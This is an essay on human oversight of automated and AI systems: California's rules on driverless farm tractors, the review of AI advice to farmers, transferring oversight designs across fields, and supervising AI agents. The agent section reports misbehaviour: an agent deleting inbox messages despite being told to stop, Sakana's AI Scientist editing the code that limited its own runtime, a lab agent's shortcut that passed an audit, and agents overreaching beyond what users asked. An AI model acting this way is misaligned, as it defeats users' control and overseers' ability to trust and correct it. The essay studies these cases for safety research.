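California has debated for years whether someone monitoring farm equipment on a screen can replace an operator on board. Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, traces the state's rule to about 1960. The current wording, from 1977, requires all self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". An operator may walk beside equipment that follows a furrow if it moves at no more than two miles an hour and the operator has a good view and stays within 10 feet of the controls. Federal safety law has no such requirement. According to the farm news service Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines.

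Equipment manufacturers petitioned for a change in 2018. The Standards Board, which writes the state's workplace safety rules, refused in May 2019 because there was so little research on the safety of driverless farm machines. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rules, then spent 19 months negotiating a trial with Monarch Tractor, a company that made an electric self-driving tractor. In August 2021 it allowed three of these tractors to work at two wine businesses under conditions that Berg attaches to his evaluation:

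- In the first stage, a trained operator stays on the tractor for at least 500 hours.
- In the second, which lasts another 500 hours, the operator can leave the tractor but must remain on site with a video feed and a way to stop it. She checks the video after every alert and at least twice an hour.
- In the third, the tractor works autonomously while the operator monitors the video.
- The tractor moves at no more than 3.1 miles an hour. It gives a warning when it detects a person 16 to 33 feet ahead, starts braking between 7 and 16 feet, and stops before anyone comes within 7 feet.
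- After an emergency stop in the second stage, the operator must speak to somebody beside the tractor before it moves again.

If the tractor detects a person but fails to brake, the operator has to stop it remotely. At full speed, the tractor covers the 9 feet between where it should have braked and the 7-foot limit in about two seconds. The operator could stop it in time if the earlier warning had made her look at the screen, which would give her nearly six seconds in all. If the tractor failed to detect the person, she would have no warning, and checking the video twice an hour would almost certainly not help.

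Monarch filed a second petition in December 2021, while the trial was still running, and reported 590 hours of autonomous operation with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg, a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, considered this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver. Even with no injuries in 590 hours, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as one in about 200 hours (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/590). Showing that injuries happen less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an injury, or 50 years for six tractors that each work 1,000 hours a year.

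The number of detections leaves out anyone the tractor failed to detect, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Frequent alerts could also be a problem for the overseer. The tractor made about 69 detections an hour, and if only a tenth of them had triggered an alert, she would have had to look at the screen about every nine minutes.

When Cal/OSHA staff visited Monarch's trial in February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the field during testing, so the trial could not show whether the tractor would avoid them. The agency recommended refusing the petition. Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board instead wanted the board to convene an advisory committee to discuss matters such as emergency stops and supervision. The board sided with Cal/OSHA, held that new rules would be premature, and asked for updates on the trial. The vote was 4 to 3, according to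 the equipment dealers' association (*FWEDA*).

### Robots in an empty field

Growers had meanwhile found a possible exception to the existing rule. If no employees are in a field, it is arguably not a workplace, and Cal/OSHA has no authority over it. A note from the law firm Haynes Boone shows that this interpretation was circulating during the Covid pandemic, and Cal/OSHA included it in a memorandum in August 2024. According to the trade magazine Rice Farming, this allowed the use of driverless orchard sprayers from the company GUSS, because growers already keep workers out during spraying. One person in a pickup truck beside the orchard monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop.

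One person can oversee eight machines while they all run smoothly. But if each machine needs attention twice an hour for three minutes each time, the overseer is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, and a sprayer that has a problem will usually have to wait. In an empty orchard, the delay may lead to some lost trees or wasted chemicals, but it would be unacceptable with people among the rows.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the winery Bonterra has been testing six robots on 200 acres of organic vineyard near Hopland since April 2026. The robots weigh about 900 pounds each and work at night, shining ultraviolet light on the vines to kill mildew without chemicals. A person in the field controls them. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, thinks this fits the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that. Under that reading, an employee who stands among the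 vines to watch the robots may turn the field back into a workplace, so the law would favour overseeing them from farther away.

### What growers and farmworkers want

Growers argue mainly that removing the driver is safer. Rollovers are the leading cause of death on tractors, and drivers may be exposed to the pesticides they spray. At a meeting reported by Agri-Pulse, Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told the board that if you remove the operator, "you've eliminated the hazard altogether". Growers also say that they can't find enough workers, that similar machines already mow California's parks and sports fields, and that no other state has such a ban.

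Farmworker advocates are mainly concerned with people on foot. At a board meeting in November 2024, covered by Agri-Pulse, Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation warned that dust, mud or branches could block or damage a machine's sensors. Mitch Steiger of the state's labour federation objected that the evidence of safety consisted of the industry's own reports. Berg warned that robots could set a pace of work that puts people at risk of heat illness and strain injuries, which sensors would not prevent.

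Both sides can be right, since they are talking about different people. Taking the driver off the tractor protects the driver, but a picker in the next row gains nothing and loses someone who might have seen her. Whether this makes the work safer overall therefore depends on the task. Driverless spraying in an empty orchard protects the driver and endangers almost nobody, while a driverless harvester with a crew walking beside it shifts the risk from one driver to the whole crew.

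In 2024 Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, suggested that a committee consider only equipment under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that moves no faster than two miles an hour. Bonterra's robots would be too heavy, although they replace a tractor and sprayer about ten times their weight. The board's chair, Joe Alioto, objected that the limits would cover so few machines that the committee could achieve little. The board set up the committee without the limits, and it met three times, most recently in August 2025.

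The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. According to Agri-Pulse, staff then set out four options. The state could allow only small, slow machines around people; require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing; approve each machine before sale and collect reports of near misses; or leave the rule alone and rely on individual exemptions. Technology companies disliked the first three, and one investor argued that a start-up that raises money for 18 months at a time can't wait a year for a permit.

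### A rule that blocks its own evidence

Monarch, whose trial was supposed to inform the board, was collapsing by November 2025, when it gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that this changed nothing. He said unions wanted data from California farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law". On his account, the board won't allow driverless machines around workers without a safety record, which nobody can produce without running the machines there.

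The impasse is real, but Miiller overstates it. Cal/OSHA can still grant experimental exemptions, and Monarch's allowed workers in the field. The trial failed to produce the evidence because the workers were kept out. Companies can also collect part of the data without an exemption by running the detection software on tractors that still have a driver. Each time the driver brakes for a person the software missed, the company can record the miss, which Monarch's count of detections could not include. These records would not show how well a remote supervisor performs, but they would indicate how often one would be needed.

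No formal proposal to change the rule had appeared by the end of August 2026, when The Mendocino Voice checked all of the year's board agendas and found no item on autonomous equipment. The staff document with the options was not public, and the Cal-OSHA Reporter's list gave no date for another committee meeting. The board was due to meet on 17 September, but no change to the rule seems to have been reported since. The county does not register or inspect the robots either, and Godwin's office learns of new ones through growers, field days and public announcements. If a robot injured someone, California would have few records for judging whether the injury was an isolated accident or part of a pattern.

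### Advice on crops and pests

A farmer who receives advice has more time to check it than a robot's supervisor has to press a stop button. If a program recommends spraying for mildew, she can walk to the vines and look. Advice is harder to check when it concerns something that is not yet visible, such as next month's disease risk or the price of her crop at harvest.

There is little research on explanations for farmers. Holzinger and colleagues observed in 2022 that most explanation methods served experts and developers rather than the people who use the system. In *Visually Explaining Uncertain Price Predictions in Agrifood*, Ooge and Verbert (2022) built a display that showed price forecasts with their uncertainty, and tried it with ten people who worked in the sector. They asked participants about usability, usefulness, understanding and trust, and found that perceptions of the display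 differed with their experience of forecasting models. The study can help designers, but it did not test whether users would reject a bad forecast.

Smallholders in poorer countries have the most to gain from AI advice and the least protection against its mistakes. Many rarely see an agricultural adviser, and a family that loses a crop may have no savings to fall back on. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh et al., 2024) describes a chatbot that had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries. At three minutes per answer, an agronomist would need 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to check 300,000 answers.

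Experts therefore have to choose what they check. They can approve the material from which a chatbot draws its answers, which guards against bad sources but not against errors the model makes in using good ones. They can also review a sample of the answers. Checking 2% would take 300 hours and cover 6,000 answers. If 1% of all answers were dangerous, the sample would contain about 60 of them, enough to show which crops or chemicals cause trouble, but about 2,940 others would go out unchecked. It would be better to have a person approve answers about pesticide doses before they are sent, and to send answers to routine questions about planting dates without review. Farmers can usually wait a few hours before spraying.

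Even a careful agronomist can judge only whether an AI's answer is right for the situation the farmer described. If a farmer mistakes a nutrient deficiency for a disease and asks which fungicide to buy, the answer may be faultless and the farmer would still waste money on the fungicide. Someone visiting the field would see the mistake. A useful trial would randomly assign villages to AI advice alone, AI advice checked by an agronomist, or AI advice with occasional field visits, and compare harvests, pesticide use and costs. The trial would take at least one season, and probably several, because bad advice may do no visible damage in a year of good weather.

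## What carries over from one field to another?

The claim that an oversight framework "transfers" from hospitals to farms can mean three things:

- As a list of questions, it transfers if asking them in the new field brings real problems to light.
- As a design, it transfers if the same arrangement of people, displays and controls would work there.
- As evidence, it transfers if results from the old field predict results in the new one.

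Some airport software uses fictional weapons to test whether screeners notice rare dangers. Whether overseers notice them matters just as much when someone is supervising a vineyard robot. The test's design needs changes, but a manufacturer could place a dummy between the rows. The evidence carries over least, because screeners inspect one bag after another while the robot's supervisor may watch an empty row for hours. If screeners caught 80% of the fictional weapons, nobody could infer from that how many dummies the supervisor would notice.

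Gaube and colleagues mainly claim the first kind of transfer. They call their template generalisable but expect the answers to vary with regulation, technology and organisational culture. Besides the head CT tool, they filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery.

### Three more cases

In the hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to meet in person and also oversees the system in real time. She has the videos and a tool that warns her of poor audio and transcription errors. These errors are more common for applicants whose first language is not English, so their scores may be too low. She doesn't have to act within seconds, but she has many applicants and little time for each. A technician compares ratings across groups of applicants,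 and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

Filling in the template showed that it could become unclear which of two designated overseers is responsible for what. For example, the manager might expect the technician to notice that the system underrates non-native speakers, while the technician expects the manager to check every doubtful recording. Each overseer in the case decides when to intervene. A fixed rule would reduce this confusion, such as requiring the manager to watch the whole interview whenever the audio falls below a set quality.

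Air traffic controllers oversee software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts flight paths, warns of collisions and recommends new routes. Each controller watches one sector of airspace, compares the software's output with radar and pilots' reports, and can override it immediately. Controllers may have much less time to resolve a conflict between two aircraft than the traffic forecast gives them, and aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while they decide. Applying the template revealed two risks: responsibility may be unclearly divided between controllers and their supervisors, and controllers may be too busy to oversee the software. Supervisors can reduce the workload by splitting a busy sector, but the hiring case has no such remedy.

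In automated insulin delivery, the patient usually oversees the system, though sometimes a parent or school nurse does. A sensor measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the pump's background dose. The patient sees the glucose trend and how much insulin is still active, and can compare them with symptoms such as shakiness. She may have minutes or hours to check a doubtful reading with a finger-prick test, change the dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians review the accumulated data about every three months, and the manufacturer can update the software.

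The risks in this case include alarm fatigue and trusting the device over one's own symptoms. Gaube and colleagues describe the patient's monitoring as continuous, but the system often works while she sleeps, so real-time oversight at night depends on an alarm that wakes her. Calling her an overseer also stretches their definition, since it is unclear whether anyone has assigned her the role.

### Features that decide whether a design fits

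Eight features largely determine whether a design that works in one of these cases would work in another. Many of the entries below come from Gaube and colleagues' cases, but the times are rough estimates and the robot's column is an illustration.

| | Hiring | Air traffic control | Insulin delivery | Head CT tool | Vineyard robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to act** | Days, but little per applicant | Moments to half an hour | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Seconds if a person is in the row |
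| **Delay before the outcome is known** | Months for people hired, unlimited for those rejected | Minutes | Hours, or years for complications | Hours to days, sometimes longer | Seconds for a collision, weeks for a wrong dose |
| **Cost of checking** | Watching an interview | A look at the radar or a call to a pilot | A finger-prick test | Reading the scan | A look at the video, or a walk to the vines |
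| **Errors are more frequent with** | Poor audio, non-native speakers | Wrong or missing flight data | Faulty sensors, wrong meal estimates | Past surgery, movement, unfamiliar scanners | Dirty sensors, dense leaves |
| **Overseer's expertise** | Trained in judging applicants | Very high | Varies; a parent may have no medical training | High | Knows vines, perhaps not robots |
| **Connectivity** | Rarely urgent | Essential, with backup systems | Wireless link that can drop | Hospital network | Radio or mobile signal that can drop |
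| **Who bears the harm** | Applicants | Passengers, people on the ground | The overseer or her child | Patients | Workers, passers-by, neighbours |
| **Safe stop** | Yes, if people then assess the applicants | None for aircraft in flight | Only if the patient doses by hand | Yes, scans return to the ordinary queue | Usually, if the command arrives |

The field is a poor guide to what will transfer. Insulin delivery and head CT both belong to healthcare, but the insulin pump has more in common with the vineyard robot. The pump and the robot both act without waiting for a person's approval, depend on a wireless link and may have only one overseer, who is busy with something else. Oversight that relies on a specialist examining every output would suit neither.

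A single feature of a field can also rule out a design. Breast screening programmes find missed cancers by following women who received the all-clear. An employer that copied this method would learn how the people it hired performed, but not how those it rejected would have done. To find out whether the system rejects good applicants, the employer would have to hire some low-scoring ones. The hiring working group at the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues also found it hard to define a "safe state" for systems that do not act in real time. Switching off the scoring is easy, but it does not help applicants the employer has already rejected because of their scores.

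The template has entries for an overseer's skills and a system's failure modes, but no separate ones for how often errors occur, how soon the outcome is known, what resources a check requires, how much time the overseer has, or whether the system can be stopped safely. Anyone moving a design to another field should add these, because error frequency alone can determine whether the same overseer raises or lowers accuracy.

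### Moving the CT design to a vineyard

Suppose a small farm buys a robot that sprays vines, and the grower supervises it through a video feed. This hypothetical version of the template starts from the CT tool's entries and shows what happens to each:

| Entry | Head CT tool | Vineyard robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task: main risks** | Missed bleed, needless treatment | Injured person, wrong dose, spray on a neighbour's land | New content |
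| **Task: known weaknesses** | Past surgery, movement, new scanners | Mud on sensors, crouching workers, weak signal | New content |
| **Real-time: overseer** | Radiologist, who also uses the tool | Grower, who also operates the robot | Double role survives |
| **Real-time: signals** | Tool's output, scan, patient's history | Alerts, video, position, wind speed, dose | New content |
| **Real-time: decision** | Own judgement, with rules for critical findings | Stop first, then investigate | New content |
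| **Real-time: powers** | Override, second opinion, escalate | Stop, restart, move to a safe place, call the manufacturer | Second opinion fails |
| **Systemic: overseers** | Senior radiologists, safety team | Nobody on the farm | Fails |
| **Systemic: signals** | Clusters of overrides, incident reports | Clusters of stops, near misses, spraying records | Survives |
| **Systemic: powers** | Retrain, restrict or suspend | Grower can restrict or suspend; manufacturer can retrain | Survives, divided |
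| **Compliance: overseers** | Compliance officers, regulators | No office on the farm, only outside authorities | Fails inside the farm |

The cycle of monitoring, assessing a risk, deciding and intervening carries over unchanged, as does the idea of passing on problems that one person cannot solve. Most of the rest needs new content. The grower can supply it only with the manufacturer's help, because she doesn't know which conditions make the robot's sensors unreliable.

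A safe stop can partly replace the missing second opinion. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan needs a colleague because the patient cannot wait indefinitely, but a grower who is unsure what the robot has detected can stop it and walk over to look, losing a few minutes' work. This only works if the stop command arrives, so the robot should also stop by itself when it loses the signal.

Remote supervision of driverless cars is a better model for the alerts than radiology is. Langer and colleagues' working group discussed an arrangement in which one person oversees a fleet without watching it continuously. The vehicles refer critical situations to the overseer but make time-critical decisions themselves. The group wanted each request to include the vehicle's location, the reason for the request and possible courses of action. A message such as "Row 14, object on the left, stay stopped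 or reverse" would spare the grower from working this out from the video. However, it would not help if the robot had failed to detect a person.

The missing senior reviewer is a bigger problem, because one farm has too few incidents to reveal a pattern. Suppose the robot has a near miss with a person once every 500 hours and works 400 hours a year. The grower would expect 0.8 near misses a year. If an update doubled the rate, she would expect 1.6, with a 20% chance of still having none that year. Across 100 such farms, the expected number would rise from 80 to 160, an increase that would be hard for a manufacturer to miss.

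Farms could adapt a design from insulin delivery, where patients also have no safety team on site. Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers review the patients' accumulated data from outside the home. For a farm, the manufacturer could pool the robots' records, and an adviser or growers' cooperative could review them several times a season. The independent reviewer matters because a manufacturer has little incentive to publicise a fault.

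No arrangement on the farm can replace a compliance office that is independent of the grower. An outside authority could do the job, but it would have to know that the robot exists, and the county where Bonterra tests its robots does not register them. Gaube and colleagues let people leave out layers that are not relevant to their context or responsibilities, and their insulin case has no separate compliance layer. On a farm, leaving out that layer could make a missing safeguard look unnecessary, so it would be safer to include the layer and write "nobody" in its entry.

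### Must every field design its own oversight?

Medicine's long experience of borrowing from aviation offers some evidence that a field need not design its oversight from scratch, even though so many entries needed rewriting. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, trace surgical checklists, simulation training and medicine's approach to incident reporting to flight safety. They also point out that patients vary far more than aircraft and that aviation has stronger central governance, so they offer aviation's lessons as principles rather than as "a blueprint".

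The surgical safety checklist shows how differently the same design can perform. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) reports that when 101 hospitals adopted checklists, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death there ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so an effect as large as the first study's is very unlikely, but a smaller benefit is possible.

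Scotland had better results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist's own effect is hard to isolate. All three studies compared patients treated before and after the change, so other developments may explain part of each result.

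Staff may also use a borrowed tool without adapting it. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Turley, Elam and Brindle, 2023), based on interviews with 51 surgical staff and administrators, found that hospitals may leave a checklist unrevised for years. Revising it could address local problems and give staff a sense of ownership.

In adopting incident reporting from aviation, healthcare copied the easiest part, which is collecting reports. The NHS reporting system, set up in 2003, had received over 4 million reports by the time of *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, compared with about 1.25 million in a US aviation system dating from 1976. Yet the article points to a lack of evidence that care had become safer. Reports prevent harm only if somebody analyses them and has the power to change something. Other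 borrowed practices have worked better. *Safety in Healthcare* cites a meta-analysis in which team training based on airline practice improved teamwork in healthcare.

This record is a reason not to transfer evidence between fields or copy a design unchanged. It does not show that each field needs its own framework, because similar losses occur within a single field. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a "decline effect", in which a promising programme achieves less in new settings. A possible example is the paper's subject, a programme to prevent infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) in over 200 English intensive care units.

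### Why accuracy drops at a new hospital

AI models can lose accuracy between hospitals even when their task stays the same. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a model that predicted blood pressure. At other hospitals, a version that used only identically defined inputs did worse than guessing the average. The drop is often smaller. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), the chance that the model ranked a random person with diabetes above a random person without it fell from 79% to 72% on outside data. Part of that fall may reflect a difference in measurement, because the outside data relied on self-reported diabetes.

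In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue that developers should expect such failures. Hospitals differ in their patients, in which tests doctors order and when, and in which machines they use. A powerful model can learn from all of this, like the hypothetical CT tool that recognised the emergency scanner instead of the bleeds. Lasko and colleagues count the same hospital at a later time as a new site.

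A model may score lower at a new hospital because the patients are different, even if the model is no less reliable. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared performance on patients who resembled those in the development data. Differences between patients seemed to explain much of the apparent loss at some hospitals, while at one the model itself appeared less reliable. But *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that adjusting for patient differences barely improved predictions across hospitals.

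These differences affect the alerts that overseers receive. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* moved models that predict deaths in intensive care between datasets while keeping the alert threshold fixed. In one direction of transfer, a model detected 44 of 117 deaths and raised 422 false alarms, almost ten for every death it detected. An overseer who had learned to trust the model's alerts at a hospital where they were usually right would have to relearn how much weight to give them.

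If differences between settings are the reason to design locally, designing field by field is too coarse, because two hospitals can also differ in ways that matter. But starting from nothing at every site would mean redoing the parts that stay the same. Lasko and colleagues suggest separating those parts from the ones that vary. They cite a system that recommended referrals from three-dimensional eye scans and was wrong 5.5% of the time on its original scanner but 46% of the time on another. The system used one model to map the layers of tissue in the scan and a second to judge disease from the map. Retraining only the first model on the new scanner reduced the error rate to 3%.

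An oversight framework could be split in a similar way. A hospital or farm would keep the questions and the monitoring cycle but work out its own signals, thresholds, staffing and stop rules. The comparison is limited because the eye system's developers knew that tissue layers were the right intermediate step and could label them. Nobody has shown by experiment which parts of an oversight arrangement can stay the same when the overseers change, so the grower still has to test the borrowed arrangement herself, starting with a dummy in an otherwise empty vineyard.

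## What can be done when people cannot keep up with the system?

An overseer with training, authority and a clear role may still be unable to keep up with the system. In the editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) conclude that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts" because AI systems have become so complex, opaque and autonomous. They still expect well-chosen human interventions to preserve accountability and safety.

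People can fall behind for three reasons:

- Speed: the system acts before anyone can respond. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.
- Volume: the system produces more than anyone can read. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe five cooperating agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.
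- Understanding: the overseer has the time and the records but cannot tell whether an action is right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

Slowing a system down gives people more time, and checking a sample gives them less to read, but neither helps someone who cannot judge the output. In a single task, an AI agent can work too fast for people to follow, produce too much for them to read and do things they cannot judge, because it turns a goal into a plan and carries it out by running programs, editing files or sending messages.

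### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between steering an agent before it starts work, monitoring it while it works and auditing its work afterwards.

An audit of the result alone missed a serious error. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps after it had finished.

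To monitor the agent, the lead researcher relied on a simple graph. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of both quickly shows whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the graph can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame. An agent can cause this error by moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, and the code will still run. The team did not watch agents continuously, so this example shows which signs are useful to look for, but not how well people notice them while an agent is working.

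Scientists steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it. With a short prompt, the agent chose its own method, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse than with a detailed prompt. A detailed prompt cost more to run and required the scientists to foresee the pitfalls themselves, so steering does not cover problems they fail to anticipate.

These cases show that a reviewer needs to know the subject as well as the software, though they come from one laboratory and can't establish how common such errors are. Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat the work.

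### How closely do people read an agent's requests?

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People who receive too many of these requests may stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

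An experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. The low stakes do not explain the decline during sessions, since they applied from the start, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

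People's own accounts are more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

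Besides approving requests, people can oversee an agent by interrupting or redirecting it while it works, as 69% said they do in Salerno and colleagues' survey. The Decoder reports, from an Anthropic study of February 2026, that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This may be a sensible move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but the figures do not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also examine the actions it asks to take.

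*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

People seem to think harder about an agent's plans than about its individual requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes and 3% of its individual requests. A user can compare a plan with her own goal, which is difficult to do with a single command. The higher rejection rate does not prove that she catches more errors, because she may reject a plan when she prefers another approach. An agent may also depart from a plan she approved.

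### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent also have to supervise it, but the information they receive is too dense and changes too fast for them to absorb. They take shortcuts, such as trusting text because it is fluent. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept their skills sharp, which is a new version of Bainbridge's irony.

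Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour such outputs, which encourage even less checking.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session. A lasting loss of skill is less certain because the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the feedback loop as a possibility but do not measure it.

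They propose remedies of six kinds:

- Deliberate friction, such as recording one's own view before seeing the agent's, or answering "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval.
- Fewer and better decisions, for example by reviewing a finished batch of related changes together and letting software check whatever needs no judgement.
- Monitoring of the overseers, by planting errors or checking whether they spend less time on each review.
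- Training in the task itself, in spotting errors and in noticing one's own fatigue.
- Breaks, rotation and shared shifts.
- Roles in which the overseer has the right expertise, does not benefit from approving the output and earns credit for careful review.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Judging by the usage figures, people do seem to adapt, but partly by approving more automatically.

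The remedies also have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and an employer could misuse records of how carefully people review. A developer who works alone with an agent cannot separate the roles, because she always benefits when the agent finishes. An advantage of breaks and planted errors is that they don't depend on people noticing their own tiredness. But Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the combination they recommend.

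### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues want people to do more of the work before an agent starts, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. The person who delegates a task writes a "normative agenda" for the agent. For the researcher whose agent handles her correspondence, it might contain:

- Purposes: answer routine messages and arrange meetings, with students first.
- Boundaries: never send unpublished manuscripts outside the research group.
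- Considerations: confidentiality and her duty to her students, for cases that no rule settles.
- Escalation triggers: ask her before replying to a journalist, or after declining three students in a week.

The agent then works without asking about each message, and she inspects the results and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues show why this can reveal patterns that she would miss if she approved each action separately. The agent might have a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as short notice or a full calendar, and still turn away mostly students over a week.

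An agenda needs something to enforce it. Passi and Singh describe how the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research agent, tried to edit the code that limited how long its experiments could run. The researcher who lost her messages had relied only on an instruction. Baum and colleagues therefore combine training that makes an agent responsive to the agenda with software that blocks forbidden actions.

Yan's experiment tested whether ordinary people can set useful limits in advance. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied each action as it came up. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions,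 while the group that decided case by case blocked 60%.

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, so allowing too much in advance was not the reason. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. They set few "never" rules, but these stopped every action they covered. Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

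### Is this still oversight?

Baum and colleagues consider the approach compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act because each task an agent performs has its own specification, action and inspection phases, all of which take place while the system is in use. Whether the approach is enough in a given case depends on the risks.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as requiring both monitoring and the ability to intervene. An agenda that nobody revisits provides neither. It is closer to a fence around a vineyard, which may make a robot safe without anyone overseeing it. Anticipatory oversight meets the definition if the researcher inspects the agent's work often enough to stop a continuing harm and can respond when a trigger is set off. If an action sets off no trigger, however, she learns of a mistake only after it has taken effect.

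Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an illusion of control, in which an organisation keeps agendas and inspection records that change nothing. An organisation can check for this by asking when an inspection last led someone to revise the agenda.

### Situations nobody foresaw

An agenda can sometimes deal with a situation its author did not foresee. The ban on sending manuscripts outside the group would also stop the agent from sending one to an impostor using an outside address. A trigger for unfamiliar situations might work too, but only if the system recognises them. Otherwise the agent has to apply the general considerations and may do so badly. Inspection can improve the next version of the agenda, but it cannot recall a manuscript that the agent has already sent.

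Listing what an agent may do is safer than listing what it may not, because software can then block anything unforeseen. But the agent will often stop over harmless actions, which tempts people to remove the limits altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent already start with permission checks bypassed.

### Other ways to reduce the burden

Organisations can also reduce what they ask of overseers, but every method leaves something for a person to judge:

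| Response | Limit it eases | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sample | Volume | What to sample, and whether that work is right |
| Escalate uncertain cases | Volume | The hardest cases, and how much uncertainty to tolerate |
| Have a second AI system check | Speed and volume | What counts as harmful or authorised, and whether the checker is good enough |
| Slow the system down | Speed | Every action, but with more time |
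| Allow only reversible actions | Speed | What can be undone, until when, and whether anything needs undoing |
| Do not deploy | All three | Whether people are better off without the system |

Random sampling works poorly when the problem is a pattern in a small share of cases. Suppose the correspondence agent handles 1,200 items a week and declines 20 requests from students. A random 5% sample would contain 60 items but, on average, only one of those refusals. The researcher would learn more by reading all the declined requests, sorted by sender, if she thinks to look for a problem with refusals.

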